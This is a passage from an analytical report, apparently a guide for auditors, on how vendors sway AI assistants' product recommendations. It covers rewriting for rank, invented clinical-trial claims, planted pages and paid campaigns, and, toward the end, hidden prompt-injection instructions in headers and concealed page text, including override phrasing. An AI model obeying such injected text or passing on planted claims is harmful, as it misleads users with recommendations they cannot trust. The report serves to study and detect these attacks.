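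The choice of rewriting model affected a listing's rank more than elaborate instructions did. Given a one-sentence request to make the description rank higher, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each raised listings by almost 0.6 of a place, while GPT-4o mini lowered them by 0.36. The effect also depended on the model doing the ranking. Averaged over the seven rewriting models that received this request, listings rose 0.64 of a place when Llama 4 Maverick ranked them and not at all when GPT-5 did. A vendor's success with one assistant is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed with another.

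### Text written to win one ranking

The effects are much larger when the writer can see the rival products and keep trying. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026) presents a method called CORE. The researchers collected Amazon's top ten search results for 200 products in each of 15 categories and tried to promote the last result in each list. Before they changed anything, that product never reached the model's top five.

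The most effective versions of CORE work in a loop. The model under test drafts a passage arguing for the product, and the experimenters append it to the product's text and obtain a new ranking. If the ranking is too far from the desired one, the same model revises the passage. The passage imitates either a shopper's reasoning about the ten products or a customer's review of a purchase that never happened. With the better of these strategies, the last-ranked product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

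In another version, the researchers optimised a short string of characters on a small open model and appended it. The string was mostly repetitive or meaningless, but it still put beauty and automotive products first in 33% to 37% of trials. A product can therefore rise a long way even if the added text contains no useful information. Software that measures how predictable a text is can easily detect such strings, but the invented reviews scored close to ordinary product text.

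The four studies differ so much in their results mainly because the writers had different goals and different information.

| Study | What the writer could do | Models that answered or ranked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Rewrite one of five pages once | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Perplexity | Up to 41% more weighted text in the answer |
| Puerto and colleagues | Rewrite one page once | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | At best 0.36 of a place |
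| Bagga and colleagues | Reword a listing without seeing the request or the rivals | Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 0.6 of a place with the best rewriting models |
| Jin and colleagues | See the request and all ten products, append text, check the ranking and revise | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, Grok-3 | Last place to first in 80.3% of trials |

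None of these experiments used the newest models available at the end of 2026. Most rewording had little effect on GPT-5's choices, which might suggest that stronger models are less easily influenced, but that result comes from one model in one experiment, so an auditor has to repeat the test on the model that made the recommendation.

### What these tests leave out

All four studies measured only the step that Tannenbaum calls selection, when the model already has the page. Unless the model names the vendor from memory, the search first has to return the page. Suppose an assistant retrieves a small vendor's page for 5% of architects' questions, and new wording raises the chance of a recommendation from zero to 80% once the page is retrieved. An experiment on selection would measure the rise to 80%, but the vendor's overall chance would rise only to 4% (5% × 80%), which could still be worth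 having.

Wording that persuades a model may not make a page more likely to be retrieved. Chu and Hou added a simple retrieval step to their skincare experiments and gave one unknown brand a claim of clinical evidence. When the model received all ten products, it chose that brand in 81% of trials. When a search system passed on only the five closest matches, those five included the brand 52.2% of the time, about as often as an unknown brand without the claim (54.9%). Other changes, such as a title that uses the words of the question, may affect retrieval more, so an auditor can't assume that rewording a page leaves its chance of retrieval unchanged.

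A website's owner can test both steps by publishing the new wording, waiting for the crawler to return, and recording how often the page appears in the search results and in the answers. A few similar pages should stay unchanged, because retrieval results change over weeks even when nobody edits the pages. An outside auditor usually can't edit the page and has to use saved copies and a replay of the search.

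### Invented evidence and sales pressure

In Chu and Hou's first experiment, the known skincare brand won every trial when all the products were identical. In the second, they tested whether language alone could change that. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose between a real brand and an invented one with the same specifications. The real brand kept a neutral description, while the invented brand's description gained a sentence or two in one of five persuasive styles.

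| Style of the added text | Invented brand's share of wins |
|---|---|
| None | about 4% |
| Clinical evidence and expert backing | 73.3% |
| Popularity with other customers | 50.7% |
| Comparison with more expensive products | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% |
| Fear of skin damage | 9.6% |

The most effective text mentioned dermatologists and a "peer-reviewed clinical trial (n=120, p<0.01)" that never took place. All five styles added text, but three had little effect, so extra length cannot explain the result. Sentences that resembled evidence changed the models' choices, while sales pressure mostly did not.

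To express this in practical terms, Chu and Hou asked how much better the product would have to be to win as often. In their earlier trials, a rating advantage of 0.1 stars had given the invented brand 64.3% of the wins, and 0.2 stars had given it 76.7%. On a straight line between those points, 73.3% corresponds to

0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) ÷ (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

By the same method, the sentence was worth a 15.3% price cut or 1.9 times as many reviews.

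The average of 0.17 stars doesn't describe any of the three models well, because the trial claim's effect varied so much between them. The claim won 69% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini, fewer than an extra 0.1 stars had won. It won 55% with Claude, which was more than any rating advantage Chu and Hou tried, and 99% with Gemini.

Stronger claims sometimes backfired. Text that vaguely mentioned dermatologists won 12% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the text claimed a Stanford partnership, a journal article and an award, the share rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini and to 100% with Gemini, but fell to 8.8% with Claude. Claude may have treated the longer list of claims as implausible, but the test used only three levels of intensity, too few to establish a pattern.

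### When every rival uses the same trick

If one sentence can affect the choice so much, competitors will copy it. In their third experiment, Chu and Hou put the known brand in a list with nine invented ones and gave the clinical claim to none, one, three, six or all nine of them. The known brand always kept its neutral description.

| Rivals making the claim | Known brand's share | Total for the rivals making it | Share for each of them |
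|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |

When only one rival made the claim, it received four-fifths of the recommendations. When all nine made it, the claim no longer distinguished any of them, and the models returned to recommending the known brand. Some models returned to it sooner than others. With three rivals making the claim, Claude and Gemini recommended the known brand 71.9% of the time, compared with only 21.9% for GPT-4o mini.

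Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if nobody had. The first half of that description fits, because making the claim is always the better choice for a rival. In 1,414 trials in which some rivals made the claim and others did not, the models never recommended an invented brand that left it out. A rival that leaves it out therefore gets nothing, while one that makes it gets at least 0.7%.

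The second half does not fit, because the nine rivals get no recommendations when none of them makes the claim and 0.7% each when all of them do. The cost of writing the claim doesn't change this. If it were worth more than 0.7% of recommendations, the last rival would be better off not making the claim, and if it were worth less, all nine would still be better off than if none had made it.

When all the rivals make the claim, they lose the much larger gain that one of them could get by making it alone. If they could agree to take turns making it, each would average 8.9% (80.2% ÷ 9), about thirteen times what they get when all of them make it. But no rival has a reason to keep such an agreement, since one that breaks it goes from nothing to a share of the recommendations. Individual and collective interests conflict here, but the situation is closer to overfishing than to the prisoner's dilemma.

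Puerto and colleagues also found that the average gain shrinks as more sellers adopt a method. This is partly because a product can climb a ranking only if another one falls, so the gains and losses of all ten must add up to zero. In contrast, when Aggarwal and colleagues optimised all five sources at once, adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% and lowered that of the top page by 30%. The researchers suggest that GEO could help small publishers compete. The percentages somewhat exaggerate this benefit, because a page with little visibility can double it with a few more words.

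In a real market, vendors would also make different claims, such as citing a trial, an award or a price, and the model could compare them. The recovery to 93.8% is most relevant to markets in which everyone follows the same advice.

### Clearer facts or imitated evidence

A rise in rank after rewording does not show whether the new text is honest. Suppose a vendor of proposal software replaces "flexible pricing for teams of every size" with its actual price per user, giving the model a fact it lacked. Another vendor adds that a study of 120 architecture firms found higher win rates among its customers, though no such study exists. Both pages might climb two places. The second vendor's sentence would have the same effect if the study were real, because the model receives only the text.

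Many GEO methods add claims to a page as well as rewording it. The three methods with the best-known gains in the 2023 GEO paper used a language model to write and add quotations, statistics or citations. In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten page included a claim of a "staggering" 70% increase in the use of robots, which the original did not mention. Improving the fluency raised visibility by 28% without requiring any new claim, so honest publishers could get part of the benefit.

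Bagga and colleagues tested whether models reward manipulation as such. Their ranking prompt told the models to mark down listings that looked misleading and to name them. They then had listings rewritten using tactics such as fake awards, testimonials and statistics. The tactics that raised listings most tended to be the ones the models flagged least, and GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the tactics. When the researchers optimised the rewriting instructions to avoid detection, the writing became more sober. Before optimisation, the models flagged text full of superlatives every time, and it lowered a listing by 4.14 places with GPT-5. Afterwards, they flagged the optimised version less than 8% of the time, and it raised the listing by 0.52 of a place.

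Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this simple defence, models reward better content more than manipulation, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models penalise text that sounds manipulative. Chu and Hou's sentence about an invented trial is short, specific and calm, and it worked on models that had received no warning. Neither study tested whether a warning would have stopped it from working.

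To separate the two kinds of wording, an auditor should first list every factual claim on the page and mark those that appear to be evidence, such as studies, ratings, awards and customer numbers. The auditor then prepares several versions and runs each the same number of times against the same rivals:

| Version of the page | What a change in the recommendation would indicate |
|---|---|
| The page as published, run twice | How much results vary by chance |
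| The same claims in plain, neutral language | The style of writing matters |
| The page without the disputed claim | The claim matters |
| The page with a neutral sentence in place of the claim | The claim matters, and not just the length of the text |

If the assistant stops recommending the vendor only when the auditor removes the claim, the claim caused the recommendation. As a further check, the auditor can move the claim to a rival's page and see whether the assistant then recommends the rival.

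Experiments on the model cannot show whether the claim is true. To check it, the auditor has to look for the study in journals or trial registers, contact the organisation that supposedly gave the award, or ask the vendor for the data. If the claim is true, the page is persuasive for a good reason, but if the vendor made it up, the page is planted content under the definition used here. Often the auditor will find no evidence either way, and should then record the claim as unsupported and check whether any source independent of the vendor repeats it.

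## Finding planted pages and fake reviews

When a vendor invents a study on its own website, readers can at least see who is making the claim. A forum post or comparison article is harder to judge because its author may be a satisfied customer, a paid writer or an invented person, and the text can look the same in all three cases. Researchers have tested how assistants handle such pages by altering saved search results. Researchers and journalists have also published false pages on the live web to see whether assistants would repeat their claims.

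### Swapping a real brand for an invented one

Luo and Chen (2026) describe a laboratory test called FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments) in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They wrote a request in Chinese for each of 225 kinds of products and services in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For example, one request was for the five screen protectors most worth buying. In April 2026 they ran a live search for each request and saved the first ten usable pages, so that every model would read the same text. They replaced the main brand on each of the top three pages with an invented one. They kept each page's address, style and surrounding praise the same, so only the name could explain a change in the recommendation.

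Twelve models answered every request once, using only the ten pages. The fooled rate is the share of cases in which the answer shown to the user names the invented brand:

fooled rate = cases that name the invented brand ÷ (models × products)

Pairing 12 models with 225 products gave 2,700 cases. The invented brand appeared in 1,154 of them, an overall fooled rate of 42.7%.

Luo and Chen also checked whether the models would produce the invented brand names by coincidence. In 275 cases with the original pages, no answer contained the invented brand, which puts the true rate below about 1.4%. In 1,680 cases with no pages, five answers contained it. The models were recommending the brand rather than warning against it. In 99% of the 1,154 cases, the brand was in the numbered list of recommendations, and in 57% it came first. Ten answers had a cautionary word near the name, but the eight clearest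 were praise, such as a foot massage described as "unlikely to fail you".

Rates for individual models ranged from 13.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Mistral's Ministral-3R. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, named the invented brand three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. In a smaller test in English, eight of the 12 models were within 10 percentage points of their rates in Chinese. Rates also varied widely by product type, as the results for five of the models show.

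| Model | Phones and computers | Restaurants | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 100% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3% | 80.0% | 51.6% |
| Ministral-3R | 60.0% | 86.7% | 73.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 22.8% | 81.7% | 42.7% |

Each category had only 15 products, so one answer changes a model's rate by 6.7 percentage points. But all 12 models had a higher rate for restaurants than for phones and computers.

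Luo and Chen attribute the differences between categories to what the models learned about brands in training. They asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, to name brands without reading any pages, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Fooled rates were lower in categories where the models agreed more on the leading brands (correlation −0.65). An unfamiliar phone brand is somewhat suspicious because training data covers the main phone makers, but it is unlikely to cover every restaurant in Shenzhen, so an unfamiliar restaurant may well be real.

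The mix of brands on the pages may also have contributed. The ten pages for a phone or computer request featured 6.8 different main brands on average, compared with 9.1 for a restaurant request. Most real restaurants were therefore the main brand on only one page, while the invented restaurant was the main brand on three and seemed to have unusually broad support.

Proposal software for architects is probably closer to restaurants than to phones in this respect. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's model rarely names the small vendors in that market without searching, so it has little prior knowledge to check an invented vendor against.

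### First place and the standing of the host

Luo and Chen also altered one page at a time, using the six open-weight models and the three categories of digital products. The fooled rate was 2% to 27%, depending on the model, when the altered page was in first place, and 1% to 4% when it was in any lower place.

Digital products had the lowest fooled rates in the main test, so a single page might have a larger effect in other categories. More altered pages increased the effect. With three altered pages at the top, the two most vulnerable models had fooled rates of 58% and 64% in the same digital categories.

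First place is also the position that outsiders can fill most easily. Luo and Chen sorted the saved pages by who controls what appears on them. News organisations and brands control their own sites, and marketplaces accept listings only from sellers, but forums, question-and-answer sites and blog platforms accept text from anyone with an account. These user-written pages held 52% of first places, about a quarter of second and third places, and 19% of lower places. These figures are minimums, because Luo and Chen counted every unidentified site as commercial. Counting those sites as user-written raises the share of first places to 67%.

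A post planted on such a site can benefit from the site's reputation. The 52% includes every first place that outsiders could in principle write for, whether or not anyone planted content there. The figure comes from one search service and Chinese-language requests, so it may differ elsewhere.

### Reasoning and invented praise

Reasoning before answering made two of the open-weight models more likely to be fooled by a brand that nobody has heard of. Luo and Chen tested both models with reasoning switched on and off, and the fooled rate was 18 percentage points higher with reasoning on for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points higher for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

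However, longer reasoning sometimes went with better answers. When models mentioned the invented brand and then rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Luo and Chen conclude that most of the reasoning was shallow and that models detected the fake only through sustained scrutiny. This is plausible, but a model may also write more when it is already likely to reject the brand, so the difference in length does not show that more reasoning would have helped.

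The models also added praise that the altered pages did not contain. The invented screen protector brand was Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second and described it as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities", a reference to a Chinese technology forum. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked it first and called it "the price-performance and reputation king". Answers that recommended an invented brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many such phrases as answers that didn't.

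If an assistant tells the architect that a proposal tool is "popular with small firms", the auditor should look for that claim in the retrieved pages. If none of them contains it, the model may have made it up, and there may be no planted post to find.

### What FORGE does not measure

In FORGE, the planted pages start at the top of the search results. Luo and Chen did not test whether such pages can reach the top in a live search, so the 73.8% fooled rate is not a shopper's chance of receiving a fake recommendation. If planted pages took the top three places in one search out of 50, a model with that fooled rate would recommend the invented brand in about 1.5% of searches.

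The altered pages may also have been unusually convincing, because most of their text came from real pages about real products. But in another comparison, Luo and Chen replaced the whole text with an invented review, and 11 of the 12 models were fooled even more often. Adding a paragraph of praise to an otherwise unchanged page had the weakest effect on average, perhaps because the page still named the real brands.

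### Invented products on the live web

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed firms that sell GEO. China Media Project (2026) describes how an industry insider working for the broadcaster promoted a smartwatch that did not exist, the Apollo-9. The insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, software sold openly on a Chinese shopping platform. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the software automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, industry rankings and customer comments. Within hours a popular chatbot recommended the watch, and three days later several assistants did.

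The investigation also covered firms that sell this as a service. *Faked Data Fools AI* (City News Service, 2026) reports that some firms told the broadcaster they could give clients' products a prominent place in AI answers for a fee. Cheng writes in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) that companies were using GEO to feed promotional articles to assistants in bulk.

*How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a researcher created a fake deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Such demonstrations show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, because a broadcaster has little reason to report a fake product that no assistant recommended.

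### The made-up concept

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) counted failures as well as successes in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In April 2026 they published articles about three topics on nine public websites, chosen largely because AI assistants often cite them. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained markers, such as a made-up statistic, that the researchers had not found in earlier AI answers or web searches. They then asked ten assistants questions about each topic every day for a week.

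| Topic | Assistants that cited an article within a week | Answers with a citation, from the first one onwards | Answers with a marker, over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude assistants that never cited an article on the topic and, for the others, the days before their first citation. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker.

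The keyboard example is the closest of the three to a product recommendation. Only Chinese assistants (Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen) cited the articles about it, and just 4 of 85 answers repeated an invented detail. An assistant can therefore cite a planted page without repeating its claims.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten other invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a bookstore. For nine of them, at least one assistant cited an article or repeated a marker within a week, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers contained a citation. The exception was an aroma storage box whose name the assistants seem to have misread. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports that topics other than the concept "mostly didn't land", which is true of the keyboard and the opinion but not of these ten.

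The follow-up used only the three websites that had worked best in the first experiment, which may explain part of the improvement. A topic counted as a success if at least one of its 210 answers was positive, but this low threshold made no difference, since even the weakest of the nine successful topics had 47 answers with a citation.

### Questions that name the invented item

An assistant asked about the Cactus Gravity Protocol has almost nothing to read except the planted articles. Researchers call such a gap in available information a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and published one page for each. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of tests with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page's content included a warning. Asking sceptical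 questions gave little protection.

Guerra and colleagues assumed that the user had already heard about the topic, for example in a parents' forum. Their questions therefore used the planted terms, as in "Is Ulvexa safe for my kids?", which asks about an invented supplement. They did not test broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. Their result is therefore hard to apply to the architect, who asks for the best proposal software without naming a vendor, and whose assistant has pages from many established companies to choose from.

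| Test | Live search had to find the planted pages | Question named the invented item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Chen | No | No | Fooled rate of 13.3% to 73.8% with three altered pages |
| Guerra and colleagues | Yes | Yes, or used other planted terms | Page appeared in 31% of tests |
| Liu and colleagues, invented concept | Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 assistants cited an article |
| China Central Television | Yes | Apparently not | Several assistants recommended one invented watch |

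Of these four tests, only the television investigation combined a live search with an ordinary shopping request, and it covered only one product. A better estimate would need many invented products, broad questions and a count of the failures. Such a study would be hard to justify ethically because real shoppers might also see the false pages.

### What a bought campaign looks like

To test how much the host website matters, Liu and colleagues also wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a website that assistants often cite and the other on one they seldom or never cite. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. In the most extreme case, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. The topics and websites differed too much to give a general rate, but the results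 support Luo and Chen's concern about planted posts on trusted hosts. Such hosts are often easy to join, as 15 of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

The researchers then paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented details. This was a single purchase for a topic without competition, so it can't be used to estimate success rates. Its main use to investigators is to show the visible signs of such a campaign. The posts appeared close together, on accounts that had previously written about unrelated businesses.

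### Companies that rank themselves first

Companies can also promote themselves without inventing anything or hiding who they are. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026) reported in June that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms on its blog. The other companies varied, but Shopify always came first. The design platform Figma had published at least six lists that put its own products first, and the project-management company ClickUp had published nearly 300.

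When a writer for The Atlantic asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, it named Shopify first. ChatGPT cited Shopify's own lists, according to Truelogic, a marketing firm that summarised the article. But Shopify is one of the best-known names in its market, and ChatGPT might have recommended it without reading them. An auditor could test whether the lists affected the answer by asking the same question with search switched off, and then with saved search results that include or leave out Shopify's lists.

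Lists of this kind are common among ChatGPT's sources. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, studied 26,283 source URLs and found that recently updated "best X" lists were the most prominent type of page. Some of the lists came from brands that had ranked themselves first.

The influence of lists may be declining in some assistants. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed more than two million citations and found that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. A change over one month could be ordinary drift, like the drift Chen and Koudas measured, rather than a decision by OpenAI to trust lists less.

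Google may instead have separated the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* draws this conclusion from 100 questions about the best business products and services, with answers collected on three dates between April and June 2026. If it is right, Google can cite a company's list but recommend the competitors listed below that company. Counting citations would then exaggerate how much companies gain from ranking themselves first.

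Signed rankings like these count as manipulation under the definition used here only if their evidence is made up. Either way, the auditor should record whether the assistant told the user who wrote the rankings.

### Why machine-written does not mean manipulative

AI makes it easier to publish fake reviews in bulk, so an investigator may want to run every cited page through an AI detector. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) did this for the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The detector, Pangram, classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, and the share was highest for environmental questions. It may be quite different for product questions, which the audit did not cover.

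Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated text is not necessarily of poor quality. It also isn't necessarily deceptive. A small software vendor might use a language model to draft an accurate page about its prices. People can also write fake reviews without using AI. The altered pages in FORGE would be hard to catch with an AI-text detector, because only the brand name had changed and people may have written the rest.

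Most machine-written pages can be honest even if planted pages are much more likely to be machine-written. Suppose 2% of the pages about a product are planted, and AI wrote 80% of the planted pages and 16% of the honest ones. The 16% comes from the audit, and the other figures are hypothetical. Out of 1,000 pages, AI would have written 16 planted pages and about 157 honest ones, so even with a perfect detector of AI writing, only about 9% of the flagged pages would be planted. A detector's result therefore can't settle whether a page was planted. It is more useful as a reason to check who published the page and whether its claims are true.

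### Signs an investigator can check

The author is usually the best place to start. A reviewer who tests proposal software for a living should be traceable through other sources, such as earlier articles, an employer or a professional profile older than the review. For a forum post, the auditor should read everything else the account has posted. A new account that praises only one vendor is suspicious, though real customers also join a forum to write about a single product. An old account proves little, since the vendor in the $14 purchase used accounts with a history. An abrupt change of subject, such as from kitchen fittings to architecture software, is more informative than the account's age.

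Payment is harder to detect. The auditor can look for sponsorship labels, affiliate links and other articles in which the same author praises unrelated companies in the same format. The auditor can also ask the author, the website's operator and the vendor whether money or free products changed hands. Liu and colleagues warn against labelling a single page as paid GEO without evidence from outside the page, because ordinary marketing can look the same.

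Publication dates can rule out a page as the cause of a recommendation. If the assistant first recommended the vendor in May, a page that went online in June did not cause that first recommendation. Publishers can change the printed date at any time, so the auditor should compare it with copies in a web archive. Many favourable articles within a few hours may indicate a campaign, but a product launch can also produce them. A page that is no longer online may still matter. After Liu and colleagues deleted their articles from the first experiment, some assistants went on citing them during the following four days.

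Repeated phrasing can reveal a common source. The auditor should search for an unusual sentence or a precise figure from the page, such as a 31% higher win rate, and find the earliest page with it. Shops often copy a manufacturer's description, and news sites print press releases, so copying alone does not prove deception. But ten copies of a claim are still one source, even if the repetition sways the model, as it did in Schuster's tests.

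Finally, the auditor should check whether the product exists outside the pages that praise it. A proposal tool should have a registered company, a working trial version, documentation and customers who can confirm that they use it. The Apollo-9 would have failed this check. A directory that lets vendors write their own entries is not an independent record. A legitimate young company may have few records. Confirming that a product exists also doesn't show that its reviews are honest, because an established company may still buy fake ones.

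None of these signs shows whether the suspicious pages affected the answer. If several of the pages seem to have a common origin, the auditor should remove the whole group from the saved search results, because any remaining copy could still supply the same claim. The auditor then replaces them with the next pages in the results and runs the question at least 20 times with each set, original and edited. If the vendor mostly disappears from the answers when the edited set is used, the removed pages were a cause of the recommendation, even if the auditor can't prove who paid for them.

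## Finding instructions hidden in pages, links and memory

A planted review gives the model false reasons to recommend a product, whereas an injected instruction may give it none. If the model follows the instruction, the vendor can appear in the answer regardless of the other evidence. An auditor who has traced a page's author and checked its claims may still miss the instruction, because browsers often don't display it.

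### Why a model can mistake page text for a command

A model receives its input as a single stream of text, with markers labelling which parts come from the developer, the user and retrieved pages. Developers train models to rank these sources in an instruction hierarchy. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes the order of precedence as the developer's instructions, then the user's, then anything a tool returns, including web pages. A model that applied the hierarchy perfectly would read a command in a page without ever acting on it.

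Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain why models still follow hidden instructions. They found that a model identifies who is speaking by how the text sounds, not by its label. If a sentence on a web page reads like a user's request, the model can treat it as one. The models' internal representations of injected text were much like those of the trusted role it imitated. Before a model had written any of its answer, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. In one test, attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning instead of the user's voice succeeded in 60% of attempts against leading models, compared with almost none without the imitation.

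Hidden instructions differ from false claims about a product, such as the invented clinical trial in Chu and Hou's skincare experiments. If that trial had been real, preferring the product would have been reasonable. A hidden instruction can change a recommendation without giving the model any false information about the product, so checking the page's facts won't reveal the problem.

To test which of the two is happening, an auditor can save a copy of the page and rewrite the suspicious sentence so that it reports the command instead of giving it. For example, the new sentence could say that the publisher has asked assistants to favour this vendor. The content stays nearly the same, but the sentence no longer sounds like a request. If the vendor then drops out of most answers, the model was probably following the original sentence as an instruction.

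### The first ranking experiments

Three groups of researchers showed in 2024 that text added to a page could change which product a model puts first. Kumar and Lakkaraju used a catalogue of invented coffee machines and added a computer-optimised string to one machine's information page. They tried this with a machine the model seldom recommended and with one that usually came second, and both reached first place more often. Pfrommer and colleagues used real product websites and a program that repeatedly revised the injected text until low-ranked products rose. The resulting attacks also worked on Perplexity.

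Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr wrote web pages that led live services, including Bing and Perplexity, to promote an attacker's product and discredit its competitors. The experiments showed that the method could work, but the models tested are now old, and developers have since put much more effort into training models to ignore commands from web pages.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

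In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) investigated whether anyone uses the method outside the laboratory. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a single site address, such as blog.example.com).

The researchers collected phrases from known attacks, mostly ones telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They varied the verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases and searched every page for all of them at once. Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about these attacks contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches, inspected them in context and kept those that functioned as instructions to a model. In Common Crawl, they kept 12,075 of 27,860 matches. These were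 on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

The 15,387 confirmed instructions also include 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. The researchers queried these services for the phrases, so these cases show what such instructions look like but not how common they are.

Most of the instructions had nothing to do with recommendations. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some have more than one.

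| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, for instance by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

An auditor who finds a command in a retrieved page has to check what following it would make the assistant do. A command to output random numbers could explain a garbled answer, but not why the assistant recommended a particular vendor. Many publishers use commands like this to keep AI systems away from their work, and an audit of recommendations can exclude those cases.

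Of the 1,521 instructions meant to manipulate reputation, 1,040 promoted content or products (on only 35 hosts), 502 were demands for positive reviews (on 85 hosts), and 48 promoted job candidates to hiring software. Nearly all of the 542 demands for citations came from a single host, which repeated one passage on 540 pages. The passage told models that each page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. That host accounts for more than a third of the reputation cases, so the number of hosts gives a better idea of how many publishers were trying to influence AI answers.

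Site operators were responsible for about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from outsiders who supplied content such as job advertisements or marketplace listings, and just under 2% were in comments and other user contributions. An instruction on a respected forum, like a planted post, may therefore not come from the forum's operator.

### Where the instructions were

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the server's response that browsers never display. More than half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, short fields of technical information that the server sends before the page. Most of these used a field named "X-AI", which isn't part of any web standard. Others were in comments in the page's code or in structured data.

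The remaining 4,608 instructions were in ordinary page elements, but many were also hard to see. When Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in a browser in January 2026, they classified 2,703 of the instructions as concealed and only 236 as visible. Most of the others had disappeared. The concealed text was usually nearly the same colour as its background, covered by another element or outside the visible part of the window.

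The concealed group probably includes some text that people could read. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Grey text on white can fall below that limit and still be legible to most people. This affects only the page elements, because instructions in headers and comments are invisible to anyone who doesn't look for them.

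Many instructions stay online for a long time. The researchers found archived copies from a year earlier for 89% of the pages that had an instruction in October 2025, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained one. An archived copy may show whether the instruction was there before the assistant first recommended the vendor.

### What keyword matching misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could find only wording that resembled known attacks, and they note that it may miss instructions that are disguised, implied or not in English, as well as text inside images. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login. A dishonest website can show AI systems a different page from the one most visitors see, and a general archive would not record the AI version.

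The search for override phrases also partly explains why 99% of the instructions reported in the paper tried to override the model's task, and why 54 templates covered 95% of cases. A polite request to mention a vendor favourably contains no such phrase, so the search would probably have missed it.

Hidden instructions may have become more common since the October 2025 snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google did not estimate how common they were across the web.

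### How often models obeyed

The researchers then tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 pages with different instructions and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. Reviewers read every summary to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable summary |
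|---|---|---|
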